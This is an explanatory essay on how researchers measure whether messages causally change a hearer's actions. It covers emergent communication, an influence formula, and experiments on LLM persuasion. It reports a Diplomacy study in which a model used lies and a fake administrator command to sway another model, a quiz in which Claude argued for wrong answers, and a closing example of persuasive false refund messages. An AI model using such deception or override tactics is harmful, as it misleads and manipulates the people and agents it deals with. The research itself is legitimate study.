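If the hearer is a program, researchers can save its state and run the turn again without the message. Many programs choose partly at random, so researchers need to run the turn many times with and without the message and compare the probability of each action. People can't replay a turn, but researchers can decide at random who receives the message. Those who receive it and those who don't then differ only by chance in other respects. The difference in how the two groups act estimates the message's average effect, but it doesn't show which individuals the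 message persuaded.

Researchers also have to decide what the hearer gets instead of the message. If England has written every turn and then goes quiet, Germany may take the silence as a threat. A message about something else is therefore often a better comparison than no message.

### Signalling without listening

Researchers who train programs to communicate from scratch have a similar problem, because nobody can tell from reading the programs' symbols whether the symbols have any effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposes two tests. A speaker shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. A hearer shows positive listening if its behaviour changes with the messages it receives. Comparing Germany's promises with its orders concerns positive signalling, but persuasion requires positive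 listening.

In one experiment, pairs of programs played a simple game in which both saw each other's payoffs, exchanged symbols, and then moved at the same time. The payoffs were random and changed every round. After training, the programs seemed to be announcing their plans, because each program's symbol carried some information about its next move. In the smallest game, the mutual information between symbol and move, which is zero if the two are unrelated, was about 0.2, compared with 0.001 when the symbols were chosen at random.

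Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before the partner saw it. The mutual information between a program's original symbol and its move was 0.198, compared with 0.202 in the ordinary version, so the original symbols predicted the programs' moves about as well when the partner could not see them. Even in the ordinary version, changing the symbol made almost no difference to the partner's choice in 89% of games with two moves per player and 99.9% of games with eight.

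The signalling was a side effect of the programs' design. Each program used the same internal layers to choose its move and its symbol, so the symbol carried some information about the move. With separate networks for the two, the figure fell to 0.028. The partners also had little to gain from the symbols, because they could predict each other's moves about as well from the payoffs alone. Similarly, Germany could truthfully announce every move to England without affecting what England did, if England never opened the messages.

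One player's messages can correlate with another's moves without influencing them. England and Germany may both be reacting to the same Russian fleet, which would make Germany seem to follow England's advice. The correlation can also be absent when the hearer acts on every message. Lowe and colleagues imagine a speaker that always announces its move truthfully and a hearer that always picks the best reply. If the payoffs are random, the best reply to the same announcement varies from game to game, so the announcements and replies look unrelated when averaged over many games.

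Some researchers recommend changing the message while holding the rest of the situation fixed, to see whether the hearer acts differently. They warn against simply switching off the channel after training, because a neural network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful.

### A formula for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of intervention into a number. Let p(a | m, s) be the probability that the hearer takes action a after message m, when s is what the hearer can see. Averaging over the messages m′ that the speaker might have sent gives

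p(a | s) = Σ p(a | m′, s) × p(m′ | s)

The influence of the message actually sent is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

Σ p(a | m, s) × ln[p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)]

where the sum runs over the hearer's possible actions. If there are several hearers, their scores are added together.

Suppose England is equally likely to suggest Sweden or to talk about the weather. Germany goes to Sweden with probability 0.6 after the suggestion and 0.2 after the small talk, for an average of 0.4. The influence of the suggestion is

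0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081

If Germany went to Sweden with probability 0.4 whatever England wrote, the influence would be zero. But the formula doesn't measure whether the suggestion made the move more or less likely. If the suggestion annoyed Germany, so that it went there with probability 0.2 after the suggestion and 0.6 after the small talk, the influence would be 0.092, slightly higher than in the case where the suggestion worked. To measure persuasion, one also has to check whether the suggested action became more likely.

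Jaques and colleagues trained programs with a reward for sending influential messages. In two apple-gathering games where all players do better if they cooperate, these programs learned faster and collected more reward as a group for most of the training. Influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding its average in less than 10% of time steps. Averaging it over a whole game could therefore make a decisive message look unimportant.

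Jaques and colleagues argue that an influential message must have been useful to the hearer, because a hearer trained only on its own reward would learn to ignore useless ones. Consistent with this, programs that were influenced more tended to earn more (correlations of 0.67 and 0.34 in the two games). These correlations could also arise because more training improves both listening and apple gathering. Jaques and colleagues concede that their argument may fail when two programs meet only once, since lying then doesn't reduce the speaker's future influence.

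The formula requires the probabilities of the hearer's actions under messages it never received. Researchers can compute these for a program they control, or train a model to predict them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening. That claim is too strong for measures of influence that cover only the hearer's next action, because a warning may not change what the hearer does until several turns later.

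### Replaying one position in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues used replays to study persuasion between language models. They set up one Diplomacy position, in the spring of 1920, in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by one of six methods: reason, a sincere apology, lies, appeals to empathy, appeals to fairness, or a fake administrator's command that the reader "must" obey. They ran one round of talks 20 times for each method and repeated the experiment with several models as Turkey, while Mistral-Small played all the other powers.

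After the talks, each power rated its relationship with Turkey on a five-step scale from "Enemy" to "Ally." Any move away from "Enemy" counted as a success. The fake command succeeded 31% of the time, and lies 11%. Apologies also did well, but reason, empathy and fairness achieved little. The size of the fake command's lead is uncertain, because its success rate is described elsewhere in the paper as similar to that of the best ordinary method.

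Every trial began from the same position, so the differences are reasonable evidence that the choice of method mattered. They are weaker evidence of how much Turkey's messages achieved overall, because Mistral-Small might have softened its label anyway in some of the successful trials. Duffy and colleagues report no trials in which Turkey stayed silent or chatted about something else. Control trials like these would have taken little compute, since replaying one phase takes about an eightieth of the text processing of a full game.

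The results also come from a single target model, and Duffy and colleagues note that others may be easier or harder to manipulate. A label records only a declared attitude, so Mistral-Small could change Turkey from "Enemy" to "Unfriendly" and still order the same attack.

### Quiz questions with known answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice quiz questions correctly. They randomly assigned 180 people to a control group that worked alone, 354 to chat with another person who tried to influence their answers, and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, they also randomly chose whether the persuader, human or AI, had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

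People who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right.

| Persuader and goal | Chose the persuader's answer | Answered correctly | Difference from working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human, for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

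The first column of figures makes Claude look nearly twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer. But most people would have chosen the right answer without any help. Measured against the people who worked alone, Claude had a slightly larger effect when it argued for the wrong one. (With two possible answers, the first two percentages in the top row should be the same, so the researchers probably scored some questions differently for the two measures. The control group makes the accuracy figures the safer ones to compare.)

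The effect of a message also depended on earlier messages. Compliance with Claude began about 13 points above compliance with human persuaders and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. Compliance with human persuaders did not decline in this way. After people had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they complied with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Resistance was not randomly assigned, so some of this gap may reflect differences between people.

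In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, accuracy was 75.3% for people working alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so its comparison between them and the model relies on the first experiment.

### Opinions and actions

Most research on AI persuasion has measured only what people say they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured what people did. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 talked with British adults about real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A randomly chosen control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

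The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation behind the petition 4.9% more of a bonus they had received.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, the true correlation could still be fairly strong. The results for particular strategies are better evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was the best way to change their opinion of the petition, but it was the least effective of the eight ways to get them to sign (16.2 points, compared with 23.7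 for a combination of all the methods).

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A message can change what someone does without changing their mind, much as England's request might keep a wavering Germany to its plan. Because opinions and actions can change separately, Mistral-Small's new labels for Turkey may not predict Turkey's orders.

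*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Relative to a neutral conversation, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and one with a fundraiser raised them by 6.6% of the bonus. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another chance to donate and detected neither effect.

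The researchers also tested why AI was more persuasive, using political opinions as the outcome. They slowed the AI's replies and cut their average length from 294 words to 55, close to what elite debaters wrote. The AI then lost its lead of about four points over debaters who had practised against it. It changed opinions less when only its speed and length differed, so at least one of them mattered. The number of factual claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effects of speed and length.

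These results come from paid participants who agreed to hold the conversations, and signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is a small sacrifice. The results still show that Cicero's low success rate, against players who knew it was in the game, is a poor predictor of how often current models would succeed.

### A controlled test of requests in Diplomacy

The petition, donation and quiz experiments support causal claims about actions because each assigned messages at random and had a control group. Replays can support causal claims about programs if some replays omit the message or replace it with a neutral one. Recorded plans can't support causal claims on their own, but they can help find requests that might have worked.

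Someone could combine these methods in Diplomacy by having a program suggest moves to human players and replacing a random half of its suggestions with small talk. The average effect of asking would be the difference between how often players made the suggested moves and how often they made the moves whose suggestions were replaced. In the example above, requests raised how often players made the suggested moves from 23% to 30%. A test would need about 600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and somewhat more because requests within one game affect each other. This is feasible, since the 24 games against Cicero contained about 2,200 attempts at persuasion.

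### Persuasive messages and true ones

Neither Y₁ − Y₀ nor the formula for influence depends on whether a message is true. England could get Germany to move to Sweden with an accurate report about a Russian fleet or an invented one, and the persuasive effect would be 1 in both cases. A speaker with an incentive to mislead would want its false messages to have this effect.

In the quiz, Claude clearly changed people's answers, but its success at doing so did not show that following it would help them. It argued for the right answer about half the time, and averaging its two results gives an accuracy of 68.8%, slightly worse than the 70.2% scored by people who worked alone.

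In the conversations about political opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that a speaker had made things up was barely related to the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The quiz-takers did grow warier of Claude, but they had ten questions to learn from, and many knew some of the answers.

A customer who reads "your refund has been processed" often stops complaining. A company could measure this effect by sending the message to a random half of its customers, and it might find the same drop in complaints whether or not it had paid the refunds.
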